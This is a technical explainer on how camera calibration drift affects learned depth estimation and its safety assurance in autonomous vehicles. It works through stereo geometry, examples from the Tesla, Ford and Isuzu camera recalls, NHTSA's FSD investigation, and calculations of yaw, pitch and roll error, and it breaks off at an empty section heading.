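# Assuring learned depth perception in autonomous vehicles when camera calibration drifts

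## Camera calibration, learned depth and what assurance means

Camera calibration measures how a camera turns points in the world into pixels. A car that drives itself or assists its driver stores the results as a short list of numbers and uses them to convert pixels back into positions, such as how far away the next car is, which lane a cyclist is in, and where the kerb begins. Neural networks now do much of the image analysis in these systems, but converting images into measurements in metres still depends on the stored numbers.

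Calibration drift is a growing difference between a camera's stored calibration values and its true ones. For example, the camera turns slightly in its mount, or its lens warms up, and the software keeps using the old values. The vehicle then uses distances that look plausible but are wrong. Assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Drift complicates this because evidence gathered with a freshly calibrated camera may not hold for the same camera a year later.

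### The pinhole camera

The simplest model of a camera is a dark box with a small hole in one side. Light from each point in the scene passes through the hole in a straight line and lands on the opposite wall, where a digital camera has its image sensor. The distance from the hole to that wall is the focal length, f, which engineers usually express in pixels. A point Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the camera's axis appears fX/Z pixels from the image centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a road sign 50 m ahead and 2 m to the right appears 40 pixels from the centre. A sign 25 m ahead and 1 m to the right appears in the same place, so a single image gives a point's direction but not its distance.

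The focal length and the image centre, together with a description of how the lens bends straight lines, make up the intrinsics: the numbers that describe how one camera maps directions to pixels. The extrinsics give the camera's position and orientation relative to another sensor or to the vehicle. Miksch, Yang and Zimmermann, in *Automatic Extrinsic Camera Self-Calibration Based on Homography and Epipolar Geometry*, combine the two, leaving lens distortion aside, in one equation:

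λp = A(RM + t)

Here M is a point in vehicle coordinates. The extrinsics, a rotation R and a translation t, convert it to camera coordinates. The intrinsic matrix A then maps the result to a pixel p (written with a 1 as its third entry), and λ accounts for the division by depth. The origin of the vehicle coordinates is on the road directly beneath the camera, so the extrinsics depend only on the camera's orientation and height.

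### Depth from two cameras

A second camera makes the distance recoverable. Suppose it sits to the right of the first, at a distance B (the baseline), and faces the same way. The point that lands at fX/Z in the left image lands at f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The difference between the two positions is the disparity, d = fB/Z, and solving for depth gives the basic equation of stereo vision:

Z = fB/d

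Stereo depth equals focal length times baseline divided by disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.5 m, a disparity of 10 pixels corresponds to a depth of 50 m, and a disparity of 5 pixels to 100 m. Because disparity is in the denominator, the same pixel error causes a larger depth error for more distant objects.

The equation assumes two cameras that point in exactly the same direction with their rows aligned, which no physical pair achieves. Software therefore warps both images before comparing them, a step called rectification. *Dive Deeper into Rectifying Homography for Stereo Camera Online Self-Calibration* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Technicians photograph a checkerboard and use the pictures to calculate each camera's intrinsics and the rotation and shift between the two cameras. The software then reprojects both images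 onto a common plane parallel to the baseline. Matching points now share a row, so the software can search for a pixel's match along one line instead of across the whole image.

Rectification can correct only the misalignment measured during checkerboard calibration. If a camera has rotated since then, the software still applies the old correction, and part of the rotation can appear as an error in the disparity.

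### Where calibration enters a learned model

A learned stereo model is a neural network that takes a rectified pair of images and predicts a disparity for every pixel. It replaces hand-written matching rules, but disparity is still converted to metres with Z = fB/d. The stored calibration is therefore used twice, first to rectify the images before they reach the network and then to supply f and B for the conversion.

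A single-camera depth network has no second view to compare. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as ill-posed because scenes of different sizes can produce identical images, as the two road signs above do. The network therefore relies on statistical cues learned from very large collections of images. Some networks predict only relative depth, which is correct up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown offset, but a vehicle that has to brake needs metric depth, in metres.

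Metric depth depends on focal length, because a longer lens makes a distant car look like a near one. Liu and colleagues recount that many early networks assumed fixed intrinsics and were trained only on images from cameras with the same or nearly the same focal length. Newer networks either take the intrinsics as an input or first convert each image to what a standard camera would have produced. The older networks' weights encode the assumed focal length, while the newer networks rely on a stored value that can go out of date. A network can also learn to assume the camera's pose. If every training image came from a camera at one height and tilt, the image row where a car's tyres meet the road is a good clue to its distance, and the network can learn to use that clue without being given the height or tilt.

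Bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors combine several camera images into one top-down map and find objects in it. One common design starts from the map and takes a point in space above the ground for each cell. The software uses the extrinsics to work out where that point lies relative to each camera and the intrinsics to find the corresponding pixel. It then copies what the network has extracted at that pixel into the cell. Other designs start from the image, estimate a depth for each pixel and place its contents on the map. Both approaches depend on projection. *3D Visual Perception for Self-Driving Cars using a Multi-Camera System* (2017), which covers an earlier generation of software, notes that projecting a scene point into an image requires both intrinsics and extrinsics, and that multi-camera methods are sensitive enough to errors in them to need frequent recalibration. When the extrinsics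 are out of date, a detector that starts from the map can fill a cell from the wrong pixels, and one that starts from the image can place a pixel's contents in the wrong cell.

### Causes and kinds of drift

Ageing and vibration cause calibration to drift gradually, while a knock or a repair changes it suddenly. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, consider gradual drift especially insidious because the system keeps operating while its sensors slowly stop agreeing. It also matters whether the change affects the alignment between cameras, the alignment between camera and vehicle, or the camera's internal geometry.

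Camera-to-camera drift is mainly a problem for stereo. In *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics*, Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026) plotted the relative roll, pitch and yaw of two cameras mounted 1.2 m apart on a car driving on a highway, and found that the angles varied significantly from one frame to the next. They explain why wide rigs are more sensitive by modeling the camera bar as a beam with a load at its free end. The beam's bending angle grows with the square of its length, so a 1 m bar is 100 times as sensitive to a given force as a 10 cm one. The team works for NODAR, which sells software that corrects this motion. They estimated the angles from the camera images, without an inertial sensor as a check, so some of the variation may be noise, but a calibration done once at the factory cannot follow movement of this kind.

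*RoboCap* (2026) reports on a fleet of devices, not cars, that record first-person data for robot learning. The makers calibrate each device at room temperature, but heat and mechanical stress degrade the calibration in use. Across a sample of 150 deployed devices, correcting the cameras' rotation was enough to realign matching points. This supports treating a small rotation as the typical form of drift between cameras, although the alignment of matching points is more a test of rotation than of focal length.

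Camera-to-vehicle drift means that a camera no longer points in the direction the vehicle's software is set up for. Miksch and colleagues note that hitting a bump can cause it. Replacing the windscreen can also cause it, because many forward cameras are mounted on a bracket attached to the glass. I-CAR's *Even One Degree Can Cause ADAS Failure* (2017), a notice from a US training body for collision repairers, relays a finding that a bracket misaligned by as little as 1° on a replacement Honda windscreen can cause problems with driver assistance. A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, suggests that problems after such repairs are common. According to *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs*, about two-thirds of owners whose crash-avoidance repairs involved a windscreen replacement had issues with the technology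 afterwards, compared with fewer than half of those whose repairs were for reasons other than glass or crash damage. A miscalibrated camera is only one possible cause of the issues they reported.

The stored calibration values can also be wrong from the first day. *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* (2021) describes how a heavy load can cause this. Calibration procedures often measure a camera against the road and assume that the suspension is at its nominal height. If the car is heavily loaded during the procedure, its body tilts, and the software stores the wrong camera pose relative to the body, even though the camera hasn't moved on the body. Assembly errors cause the same mismatch by misaligning the camera itself, and Tesla recalled cars in 2023 because of tilted cameras.

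Evidence conflicts on whether camera intrinsics drift. Miksch and colleagues consider constant intrinsics a reasonable assumption for cars, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which intrinsics stayed relatively stable through crashes and long vibration. But *Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications* (2020) reports four checkerboard calibrations of one camera during a drive of about 12 km, in which the horizontal focal length rose each time, from 1,810 to 1,935 pixels, a spread of 6.6% of the average. If both lenses in a stereo pair changed that much, calculating distance as Z = fB/d with the old focal length would make every distance about 6% too short. Driving over speed bumps produced no change larger than the calibration error, which the paper suggests is because distance driven matters more than single shocks. The camera warming up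 during the drive could also explain the rise, and four measurements are too few to separate the effect of warming from that of distance.

Temperature changes shift a camera's internal geometry. In *Raspberry Pi* modules, which are small hobbyist cameras, *Assessing the Influence of Temperature Changes on the Geometric Stability* found that the effective focal length and image centre shifted as the temperature rose and fell, and that image points did not return fully to their starting positions. *Temperature Compensation Method for Digital Cameras in 2D and 3D Measurement Applications* reports similar hysteresis. It also reports that the drift depends on the camera's orientation relative to gravity, so a correction for one orientation becomes very inaccurate in another. *Stability Analysis for a Multi-Camera Photogrammetric System* adds handling and movement of the sensor or lens mount as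 causes of instability. None of the three papers covers automotive cameras, which manufacturers design for harsher use, but they are reason enough to check that intrinsics are stable before relying on that stability.

### The example rig

The example rig is a pair of forward-facing cameras with round numbers. All of its values are illustrative and describe no production car.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
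|---|---|
| Focal length | 1,000 pixels |
| Baseline | 0.5 m |
| Camera height above the road | 1.5 m |
| Drift | 0.1 degrees |
| Image shift from that drift, near the image centre | about 1.7 pixels |
| Disparity at 10, 25, 50 and 100 m | 50, 20, 10 and 5 pixels |
| Road surface at 50 m, seen by a level camera | 30 rows below the horizon |

The image shift is the focal length times the tangent of the angle. A turn of 0.1 degrees, a tenth of the bracket error in the I-CAR notice, is hard to see on a camera bracket, and it moves the line of sight by about 9 cm at 50 m. The baseline is within the 7.5 cm to 1 m range that Jiang and colleagues list for commercial stereo cameras. By their beam rule, the rig is 25 times as sensitive to a given force as a camera with a 10 cm baseline. The focal length is fairly small, and the same turn would shift the image by more than 3 pixels with the camera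 from the stop-sign drive.

### Confident error and the two senses of "calibrated"

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, and Possenti and colleagues apply these terms to sensors. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. If a camera has turned but its stored extrinsics have not been updated, the mismatch is a fault. The resulting wrong distance is an error, and if the car then does not brake when it should, that is a failure.

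The errors that matter most here are confident errors, which are wrong outputs that the system gives a high score or a low uncertainty. Mud on a lens degrades the image, and a network may react to that, whereas a camera that has turned by 0.1 degrees still produces a sharp image of an ordinary road. A detector can give a car a score of 0.98 and place it several metres from its true position. The score may still be reasonable as an estimate of whether the object is a car.

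The word "calibrated" has two unrelated meanings here. A camera is calibrated when its stored parameters match its real geometry, whereas probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, about 900 of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9 should be real objects. For predicted intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. A well-calibrated camera can supply images to an overconfident network, and probabilities that were accurate on test images can become inaccurate when a camera moves. Below, "calibration" alone refers to the camera, and "statistical calibration" refers to the probabilities.

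### What assurance asks for

A manufacturer that claims its system is acceptably safe has to specify the use and conditions the claim covers, and then support it. Manufacturers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For a depth model, the manufacturer needs to state how much calibration drift the vehicle may experience, how large the resulting distance errors become, and what happens when the drift exceeds the stated amount. The evidence can support claims of three different strengths.

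The weakest kind of claim is a tested claim. Engineers turn the cameras of the example rig by 0.1 degrees, physically or in software, run the model on recorded drives and report the errors. The result holds for those drives and those turns, and engineers must judge whether it extends to other roads. Calibration is also tested less than it could be because, as Possenti and colleagues observe, public datasets for adverse driving conditions focus on weather and largely underrepresent calibration faults.

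A statistically bounded claim makes a numerical statement about untested cases, for example that at least 95% of predicted distance intervals will contain the true distance. The mathematics can be exact, but it assumes that new cases resemble the sample from which the engineers computed the bound. Calibration drift undermines that assumption, so a bound computed from freshly calibrated cameras is not guaranteed to hold once the cameras drift.

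A proved claim holds for every member of a stated set, including those never tested. For a neural network, this usually takes the form of a certified bound, a mathematically proved limit on how far the output can change over that set. An example is a proof that, for a given image, turning the camera by up to 0.1 degrees changes the predicted distance by at most 2 m. The proof does not cover a turn of 0.2 degrees, or any effect of real camera movement that the mathematical description leaves out, such as new parts of the scene coming into view at the edge of the image. The bound also limits how much the prediction changes, not how wrong it is. A network that predicts 60 m for a car at 50 m, and still predicts 60 m for every turn within the limit, satisfies the bound.

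## The 2023 Tesla recall for tilted cameras

On 14 July 2023 Tesla notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that it was recalling 1,337 cars because their forward-facing cameras might be tilted too far up or down. The recalled cars were Model S, Model X and Model Y cars from the 2023 model year, built between 17 January and 13 July 2023. Tesla estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-489* (2023) that 80% of them, or about 1,070, had the defect.

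According to Tesla, if a camera's pitch (its up-or-down tilt) was outside the specification, some safety functions could switch off without alerting the driver, including emergency braking, collision warnings and lane keeping. Drivers might then rely on functions that were not working. Tesla entered "N/A" where the recall form asks for any warning that can occur. It did not give the permitted range of pitch or the size of the error in the affected cars. It also did not report the cause in the field provided, although its chronology mentions a confirmed root cause.

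### From investigation to repair

Tesla began investigating on 23 May 2023, when the number of customer cars with an out-of-specification camera pitch was rising. From 9 June it reviewed pitch data to assess a suspected cause and began a risk assessment. It also searched its design specifications, manufacturing records and vehicle data to identify the affected cars. It finished this work on 7 July and decided on a recall the same day. The recall covers Model Y cars built as late as 13 July, six days after that decision.

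By the time it filed, Tesla had identified 83 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, and it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths. The claims and reports all arrived between 8 June and 13 July, more than two weeks after Tesla began its investigation. Tesla does not explain how it noticed the problem, but the dates suggest that data from the cars alerted it before owners did. The 83 claims were about one for every 13 cars estimated to have the defect. This ratio is rough because many owners had had their cars for only a few weeks, but it is what one would expect if few drivers could notice the fault.

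In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla promised a free inspection lasting a few minutes and, if the camera needed adjusting, a repair of less than 20 minutes. Tesla also narrowed the range of camera pitch that the factory would accept in new cars, and required an inspection before delivery for any car whose camera pitch it had not yet confirmed. The narrower range may mean that some cameras had passed the factory's check despite being tilted too far for the safety functions.

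Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V-489* (2025) lists 788 cars as completed by the end of September 2023, less than three weeks after the planned mailing date for the owners' letters, and 1,042 by the end of the year. Progress then slowed, with totals of 1,102, 1,120, 1,144 and 1,161 for the four quarters of 2024, which left 176 cars, or 13%, outstanding. The totals include cars that technicians inspected but did not need to adjust, so they cannot confirm the 80% estimate.

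Before the 2023 recall, Tesla had already told technicians in a 2018 bulletin, *SB-17-17-002 R3*, that the forward camera on some earlier Model S and Model X cars might not meet Tesla's internal specification for pitch. Technicians corrected those cars by fitting a different mounting plate behind the mirror.

### The pitch data on board

Tesla identified the recalled cars partly from "onboard camera pitch angle data". The cars' computers therefore held an estimate of the pitch angle that was out of range, but the drivers received no warning.

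Tesla's service instructions suggest a source for such an estimate. In Tesla's *Camera*, a procedure for checking the pitch of forward-facing cameras, a technician parks the car on flat ground and places a target directly in front of it, with red tape 128 cm above the ground. The car's touchscreen shows the camera image with a blue line at the ideal height and a green line on either side. If the top of the tape falls between the green lines, the pitch is acceptable. Otherwise, the technician removes the mirror and turns an adjustment screw with a special wrench. One full turn changes the pitch by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees, so the example rig's 0.1-degree drift equals a fifteenth to a fifth of a turn.

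The mechanical adjustment only brings the camera within range. The owner then has to drive the car manually for up to 100 miles while the software calibrates itself. Tesla (2023) gives the same instruction for the Model Y, one of the recalled models. Software that estimates a camera's angle from ordinary driving can keep doing so after calibration. These later estimates are probably the source of the pitch data, although Tesla does not confirm this in the recall documents.

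Software can also compensate for a small tilt. On the example rig, a tilt of one degree moves the image by about 17 rows, and the software could correct most of the effect by shifting the part of the image it uses by the same amount. With a large enough tilt, the part it needs lies beyond the edge of the sensor. *APP_w142_fwdCamPitchProblem*, a page by Tessie, which makes an app for Tesla owners, describes a Tesla alert for this situation, when the pitch is too far out for the computer to compensate with "dynamic cropping". The message tells the driver that active safety features are unavailable and that the camera needs alignment. The page is undated, so Tesla may have added the alert after the recall, or the alert may have existed in 2023 and failed to appear in the recalled cars.

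Tesla did have a message for a related condition, when a camera is still calibrating itself. A driver who tries to engage an Autopilot feature during calibration, such as automated steering, sees a notice that the feature is unavailable. This works for features that a driver switches on, but emergency braking normally runs in the background, so a driver would not find out that it is off until the car fails to brake.

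### Functions that are off and functions that are wrong

The failure in Tesla's filing is a function that is off without any warning to the driver. A tilted camera could also cause a confident error, in which the function keeps running but the network estimates the wrong distance. Tesla does not report that any of the recalled cars misjudged a distance, braked late or braked for no reason. The filing is evidence that cameras leave the factory outside their specification and that drivers may not learn of it, but it should not count as a documented case of wrong depth.

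It is also unclear whether the recalled cars had calibration drift in the strict sense. If the onboard data were accurate, the software had the correct pitch for a camera that was pointing the wrong way. Switching off emergency braking could then have been a reasonable response to a camera outside its working range, and the defect would be the failure to notify the driver. Tesla does not say whether the software was designed to switch the functions off or they stopped working for some other reason.

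The two failures need different remedies. When a function is off, the vehicle's software can in principle report that with a warning light, so the driver again knows what the car will do. When the software makes a confident error, it detects no fault to report, so something else has to detect that the measurement is wrong before the car can warn anyone.

### Recalls at Ford and Isuzu

Ford's 2020 recall of 24 Mustangs comes closer to a case in which a function stays on but works incorrectly. According to Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-306* (2020), the forward-looking cameras were misaligned to the vehicle, which could degrade collision assistance, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, the driver alert system and automatic high beams. Ford entered "None" under possible warnings. The company traced the misalignment to calibration equipment that workers had set up incorrectly after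 a changeover at the assembly plant. The plant built the affected cars on 10 and 11 February 2020 and corrected the equipment on 12 February.

"Degraded" implies that the functions remained on, but Ford did not measure how well they performed. Its engineers listed the functions that might be affected and did not recommend further testing, citing "the level of misalignment", which Ford does not state. The company knew of no accidents or injuries.

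Ford discovered the fault because some cars at the plant stored a diagnostic trouble code, a fault message for technicians, indicating that the camera's calibration was missing. The code led the plant to the incorrect equipment, and the plant held back most of the affected cars. It is much easier to build a check for a missing calibration than for a wrong one, because software can detect that a value is absent without knowing what it should be. If every car had stored a plausible but incorrect value, this check would have found nothing.

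The third recall covers 242 trucks sold under the Isuzu, Chevrolet and Hino names, according to Isuzu's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-017* (2023). Contractors had lengthened the trucks' frames as a factory option, which increased the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, from 176 inches to 200 or 212 inches. Nobody recalibrated the driver-assistance camera or the module that controls the anti-lock brakes for the new wheelbase. An Isuzu dealer bulletin identifies the camera as a stereo camera.

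Isuzu says that in curves, emergency braking might start late and then slow the truck more sharply, and adaptive cruise control might follow the vehicle ahead 8 to 10 m more closely than it should. At 80 km/h, a two-second gap is about 44 m, so this would shorten it by roughly a fifth. Isuzu's is the only one of the three filings that gives the size of an error in a function that is still running. Isuzu describes the shorter gap as a possibility and does not report any case of it.

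Isuzu does not explain why the problem appears in curves, but the reason is probably geometric. At a given steering angle, a truck with a longer wheelbase follows a wider arc, and at low speed the radius is roughly proportional to the wheelbase. Suppose a truck with a 212-inch wheelbase is following a curve with a radius of 200 m, and its software predicts the path from the steering angle and the old 176-inch wheelbase. The predicted radius is 166 m. At 50 m ahead, the predicted path lies about 1.3 m inside the real one, about a third of the width of a typical US highway lane. The software could treat a vehicle directly in the truck's path as partly outside it and react late, even if the camera measured the distance to that vehicle correctly.

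The correction also involves the whole vehicle. General Motors' *N232396501 ABS Module and Frontview Camera Module Reprogramming* (2023) gives instructions for two of the Chevrolet trucks. Technicians start with an unloaded truck on level ground and find its centreline with plumb bobs and a laser. They measure the camera's height and its offset from the centreline, then place a target 4.65 m from the bumper, and later 7.65 m, each time to within 2 cm.

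### Drift after delivery

All three problems began before the vehicles reached their owners. Neither these recalls nor NHTSA's current investigation of Tesla's cameras concerns a camera that was correctly aligned at delivery and moved later. The closest case is in Tesla's *Technical Service Bulletin SB-19-15-002 R1*, which covers some Model 3 cars whose camera brackets were not properly secured to the windscreen. A loose bracket could let a camera move while the car is in use. As a precaution, Tesla disabled Autopilot features on all suspect cars until technicians had carried out the bulletin's work. However, the looseness came from manufacturing, and the bulletin is not a safety recall.

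The recall is weak evidence about how often cameras drift in use. Recalls are suited to defects that many vehicles share, such as those caused by two days of production with the wrong equipment setting. A bump or a badly fitted windscreen misaligns the camera in one car at a time, and a repair shop may correct the problem without the manufacturer or NHTSA connecting it to other cases. For the same reason, the problems that owners reported to IIHS after windscreen replacements would be hard to find in recall records.

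### NHTSA's investigation of degraded vision

NHTSA is investigating a much larger group of Teslas over a different camera problem. On 18 March 2026 it opened investigation EA26002 into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The alleged defect involves glare, fog and airborne dust, not camera calibration.

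FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla added software meant to detect when poor visibility has degraded the cameras' performance and to warn the driver. NHTSA counts nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and is examining six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

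NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 because of four crashes. It has since become an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last stage before a recall.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passes between a loss of visibility, its detection and the alert to the driver. It also asked which conditions the software cannot recognise, and how often two versions of the detector had missed real problems or raised false alarms. Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Nearly all of these questions also apply to a monitor for calibration drift. However, evidence that a detector works in fog would not show that it can detect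 a tilted camera, because the tilt leaves the image sharp.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply. The investigation still appeared to be open in early October 2026, with no recall announced.

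## A stereo pair whose cameras turn relative to each other

A stereo pair is sensitive to any movement of one camera relative to the other. If the bar that holds both cameras of the example rig turns by 0.1 degrees, the software gets an object's direction slightly wrong and its distance almost exactly right. If only one camera turns, the distance can be wrong by many metres. Both the size of the error and the chance of noticing it in the images depend on the axis of the turn: yaw (left or right), pitch (up or down) or roll (about the line of sight).

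### The distance error from yaw

Suppose the right camera turns towards the left one by a small angle ψ, measured in radians. Points near the centre of its image move about fψ pixels to the right. Their positions in the left image stay the same, so the disparity shrinks by fψ. On the example rig, 0.1 degrees is 0.001745 radians and the shift is 1.75 pixels. The software still divides fB by the disparity, so it places an object at distance Z at

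Z′ = fB / (fB/Z − fψ) = Z / (1 − Zψ/B)

If the right camera turns outward, away from the left one, the minus signs become plus signs. An inward turn reduces the disparity of an object at 50 m from 10 pixels to 8.25, which the software converts to about 61 m. An outward turn increases it to 11.75 pixels, or about 43 m.

| True distance | True disparity | Distance after a 0.1° inward turn | Distance after a 0.1° outward turn |
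|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 50 pixels | 10.4 m | 9.7 m |
| 25 m | 20 pixels | 27 m | 23 m |
| 50 m | 10 pixels | 61 m | 43 m |
| 100 m | 5 pixels | 154 m | 74 m |
| 200 m | 2.5 pixels | 662 m | 118 m |

After the inward turn, the two lines of sight, which the software treats as parallel, cross B/ψ = 286 m ahead. The software computes an infinite distance for an object at that point. Anything farther away has a negative disparity, which doesn't correspond to any distance. After the outward turn, the software computes a distance of 286 m even for a mountain on the horizon.

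A higher-resolution camera does not reduce the depth error caused by a turn of the camera, because the focal length cancels out. In *Hierarchical Deep Stereo Matching on High-resolution Images*, Yang, Manela and colleagues (2019) give the usual expression for the depth error of a stereo system, ΔZ = Z²Δd/(Bf), where Δd is the error in disparity. They conclude that higher resolution, which increases f in pixels, is the most promising way to reduce the error. That works when Δd is fixed in pixels, as matching errors roughly are. But a turn through an angle ψ produces a Δd of fψ, which grows with the focal length and leaves a depth error of about Z²ψ/B. A longer baseline reduces the error for a given angle. But by the beam rule of Jiang and colleagues, doubling the length of the bar quadruples the angle that a given force produces, so the depth error doubles.

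Averaging over many frames does not remove the error either. *Why Having 10,000 Parameters in Your Camera Model is Better Than Twelve* (2019) explains this for small depth cameras with a 5 cm baseline. A calibration error of 0.05 pixels in disparity causes a depth error of about 0.6 cm at 2 m, which is a bias because it stays constant over time. The disparity shift on the example rig is 35 times as large as that 0.05-pixel error.

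Whether it is safer for a car to appear too close or too far away depends on how the vehicle decides to brake. Suppose the vehicle is 50 m from a stopped car and approaching at 20 m/s, so the true time to collision is 2.5 seconds. It estimates its closing speed from successive distance measurements. After the outward turn, it measures a distance of 43 m and a closing speed of 14.5 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 2.9 seconds. After the inward turn, it measures 61 m and 29 m/s, which gives 2.1 seconds. A controller that brakes based on distance would therefore brake late after an inward turn, and one that brakes based on time to collision would brake late after an outward turn.

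### Row alignment

Yaw hardly disturbs the row alignment that stereo matchers depend on. A point x pixels to the side of the image centre and y pixels above or below it moves vertically by about

fψ × xy/f²

At x = y = 500 on the example rig, the vertical shift is 0.44 pixels, a fifth of the horizontal shift at the same point. It is zero along the central row and the central column. The matcher still finds the same bumper in the other image, with the same texture and on nearly the same row, and measures the disparity accurately. Because the match is good, the network's confidence is unlikely to fall much.

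Match quality is therefore a poor indicator of yaw. *Elastic3D* (2025), a paper on converting ordinary video to stereo, tested a score for how well features match between two views. The score stayed largely stable however far one view moved sideways, because the feature matcher behind it is designed to be insensitive to such movement.

A sideways shift of one camera's image centre, which can happen when the camera warms up, has almost the same effect as yaw. The shift moves every point horizontally by the same amount and not vertically.

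Pitch and roll mainly move points off their rows. The table shows the effect of turning the example rig's right camera by 0.1 degrees about each axis.

| Turn of 0.1° | Disparity error at the centre | Row error at the centre | Disparity error at x = y = 500 | Row error at x = y = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 1.75 pixels | 0 | 2.2 pixels | 0.44 pixels |
| Pitch | 0 | 1.75 pixels | 0.44 pixels | 2.2 pixels |
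| Roll | 0 | 0 | 0.87 pixels | 0.87 pixels |

Large row errors visibly damage the depth map. Muhovič and Perš (2020), in *Correcting Decalibration of Stereo Cameras in Self-Driving Vehicles*, used calibrations from other dates to process images from a stereo rig on an unmanned boat. For one image pair, the matcher found 174,877 valid disparities with the right calibration and 4,498 with a wrong one. They describe a greatly reduced number of matches as the main symptom of a decalibrated rig, and a dangerous one, because the boat may not detect obstacles at all. Software can at least detect this failure by counting the missing pixels.

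Muhovič and Perš correct the calibration by searching for the camera angles that give the most matches. These angles were not always the closest to those from a checkerboard-style calibration. They attribute this to imperfections in that calibration, which is possible, but the same result would occur if the match count barely changed with yaw.

### A wrong baseline length

Comparing the two images cannot reveal an error in the stored baseline. Suppose the distance between the cameras grows by 1% and the stored value stays the same. Every disparity grows by 1%, and every computed distance is about 1% too short. The images are identical to those that a rig with the stored baseline would take of a world 1% smaller. *MAGIC* (Xu and Xiang, 2026) uses the proportionality between disparity and baseline to train stereo networks. It multiplies the disparities that one network estimates for one baseline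 by the ratio of two baselines, and uses the results as training labels for a second network that receives images of the scene at the other baseline.

Ling and Shen (2019), in *High-Precision Online Markerless Stereo Extrinsic Calibration*, note that a wrong baseline length adds no invalid pixels to the disparity map. They call this very desirable, because obstacle detection needs many valid pixels. For assurance it is a disadvantage, because the error does not show in the disparity map. Muhovič and Perš could not recover the baseline from images and suggest adding an absolute range measurement, for example from a single-beam sensor.

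An error in the stored baseline usually has a small effect on depth. Muhovič and Perš found that the relative position of their cameras changed by up to 8 mm between calibrations. If all 8 mm were along the baseline of the example rig, the estimated distance to an object at 50 m would be wrong by about 0.8 m. The stored baseline would have to be about 10 cm too long to have the same effect at that distance as 0.1 degrees of inward yaw.

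### Drift on real rigs

The largest set of measurements comes from wearable cameras. *RoboCap*, which describes a 250 g hat with two stereo pairs, reports that the relative rotation between cameras in its fleet had shifted by 0.2 to 1.1 degrees from the factory calibration, with a median of about 0.5 degrees. Matched points lay 1 to 5 pixels from the lines predicted by the stored calibration (the epipolar residual), and distances measured at arm's length were off by 1 to 2 cm. On the example rig, 0.5 degrees of yaw would make an object at 50 m appear to be at 27 m or 393 m, depending on the direction of the yaw.

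Unlike cameras mounted on a car, these hats are put on, taken off and carried around. The makers cite a similar bend of about 0.4 degrees in Meta's Aria research glasses just from taking them off. The figures also don't separate yaw from other rotation. With the hat's focal length of about 600 pixels, 0.5 degrees of pure yaw would shift disparities by about 5 pixels, which by the makers' rule of thumb is a depth error of roughly 5 cm at 0.65 m. They observed smaller errors, which suggests that yaw was usually the smaller part of the rotation.

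The figures for vehicles each come from a single rig. Muhovič and Perš calibrated their boat's stereo cameras 11 times in seven years, and the cameras' relative rotation differed by up to 2.5 degrees between calibrations. They usually recalibrated after noticing that stereo matching had got worse. Their data therefore favour drift that misaligns image rows, and a yaw error alone might not have prompted a recalibration.

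NODAR (2024) measured the relative movement of two cameras 1.1 m apart in the upper corners of a car's windscreen. Over about eight minutes on a smooth highway at roughly 130 km/h, their relative pitch changed by about 0.02 degrees, or 2 pixels on these high-resolution cameras. NODAR also calculates that a 10g shock bends a 1 m aluminium bar by 0.108 degrees. By the beam rule, the same shock would bend a bar as long as the example rig by about 0.027 degrees. The example drift of 0.1 degrees is therefore larger than expected from ordinary vibration in a rig of this size, and better fits a lasting change, such as a slipped mount. But even 0.02 degrees of yaw would make an object 100 m away appear to be 93 m or 108 m away.

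In slides from 2022, NODAR shows a possible case of wrong depth from a real car, using an image pair from a public Ford dataset. With the dataset's rectification, a bridge appeared farther away than it was, as it would with an inward yaw. NODAR compared this depth map with one from calibration software it sells, so the example is not independent evidence. The slides also don't show which camera parameter was wrong.

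Trucks can carry wider stereo rigs, which allow more movement between the cameras. Kumar, Mannan and colleagues (2024) mounted two cameras 2 m apart above the cab of a semi-truck for *Flow-Guided Online Stereo Rectification for Wide Baseline Stereo*. They report that vibration can make the original calibration incorrect during a drive, and that temperature and stress can stretch and twist the mount. Software that re-estimates the cameras' relative rotation during driving reduced average depth error by 63% and 51% in tests of two learned matchers, DLNR and HITNet, on the truck recordings and on KITTI, a public driving dataset. These reductions show that rotation matters for learned matchers on real vehicles, but they do not separate the effect of yaw from those of pitch and roll.

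### Tests of learned matchers under miscalibration

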